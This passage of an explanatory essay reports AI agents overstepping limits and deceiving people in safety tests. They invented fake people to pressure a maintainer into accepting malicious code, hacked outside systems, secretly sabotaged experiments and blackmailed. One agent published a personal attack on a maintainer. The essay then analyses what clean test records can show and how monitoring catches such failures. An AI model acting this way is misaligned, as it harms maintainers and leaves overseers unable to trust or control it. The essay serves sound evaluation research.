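In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to accept the code. A human reviewer rejected it, and AISI found no resulting harm. The same day, a second testing organisation also disclosed cases in which the two companies' models had targeted outside systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

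The maintainer was a real person, so "it was only a test" is a poor description of these events. The agent also chose to deceive without being told to, which counts against the view that AI will trick people only if we instruct it to. However, AISI had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the companies' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI says that it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents understood that their actions were real.

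The 8% is therefore not an estimate of how often models misbehave in ordinary use. It combines one model that misbehaved in a fifth of its runs with five that never did, so it depends on how often AISI happened to test each one. One agent also left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

In *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic judges that its models are not yet capable enough for failures like blackmail to pose catastrophic risks, but admits that its methods can't rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action by itself. Readers may distrust the first statement because Anthropic sells the models, and Quanta's essayist distrusts statements like the second because frightening stories make a product sound powerful. Since an argument from motives can discredit anything a company says, it is better to ask what each statement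 is based on. Anthropic's judgement about risk depends on measurements of what the models can do, while its admission concerns something it has been unable to measure. The pauses in training that followed the incidents suggest that the companies didn't regard this gap as trivial.

### What a clean record allows

Suppose a company tests an AI agent 300 times and it never misbehaves. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of getting through 300 independent runs without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. That is unlikely but far from impossible. In general, if the failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians often take as an upper limit the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is

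*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

An agent that completes 300 runs without a failure could still fail 10,000 times in a million uses. That figure is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. Predicting that the agent will fail 10,000 times is the same mistake as reporting the flood engineer's worst case as the expected level of the river.

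How much a clean record should reassure us also depends on what we thought before we saw it. Suppose a buyer thinks an agent's failure rate is equally likely to be 0% or 1%. Twenty perfect runs lower the probability of the 1% rate only from 50% to 45%. Three hundred perfect runs lower it to about 5%.

The ten models that never secretly sabotaged the experiment had 200 clean runs between them, which gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the rate of secret sabotage. But that limit applies to a model picked at random from the ten. Each model had only 20 runs, so the limit for any particular one is about 14%. Across all twelve models, secret sabotage occurred in 12 of 240 runs, or 5%, although one model did it in more than half of its runs and ten never did it.

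The formula also assumes that the checkers notice every failure. If they notice only half, 300 runs without a detected failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 2%. Secret sabotage is the kind of failure they are most likely to miss.

A larger problem is that many agents may fail at the same time. If each of 10,000 agents has an independent 1% chance of misbehaving each day, about 100 will misbehave every day, and a company will soon notice. If all 10,000 misbehave together on one day in a hundred, the average is the same, but 300 tests run on any other day will find nothing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were closer to the second pattern.

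Finally, test runs can show how often an agent will misbehave in ordinary use only if they resemble that use. Applying AISI's 8% to a million uses gives about 80,000 with unsanctioned actions, but this is not a meaningful estimate because hardly anyone uses an agent under the test conditions. Clean runs on easy or familiar tests are also weak evidence that an agent will behave well in ordinary use.

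### What would be better evidence

Misbehaviour outside tests would be more informative, and Lynch and colleagues mention a case. An AI agent offered code to a software project, and after a maintainer rejected it, the agent published an article attacking him personally to make him change his mind. One such case refutes the claim that agents misbehave only in tests. We can't infer a rate from it, because nobody has counted the agents that accepted a refusal.

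A company could estimate how often its model misbehaves by checking a random sample of real sessions for harmful actions, including concealed ones. If it found none in 300,000 sessions and its checks were good, the upper limit would be about 10 failures per million. Outside researchers could add tests they had kept secret from developers, and compare how a model behaves when it does and doesn't appear to suspect a test. Good results on all three would justify much more confidence than a perfect score on a famous scenario, at least for models and uses like those in the sample.

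The case for alarm would be stronger if agents with the usual safeguards on attacked or deceived people during tasks they could complete honestly. Harm that didn't help with the task would be a worse sign, since trying to get a passing score couldn't explain it. So would misbehaviour that returned in new forms after developers had trained a model to stop.

According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to look for some of this evidence after serious incidents by finding out whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances, whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's remedy deals with the cause. If investigators trace an attack to training that rewarded cheating, developers can change that training and check whether the behaviour disappears in unfamiliar situations. If nobody can find the cause, a test that finds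 no misbehaviour is much weaker evidence that the remedy worked, because the developers won't know which situations to test.
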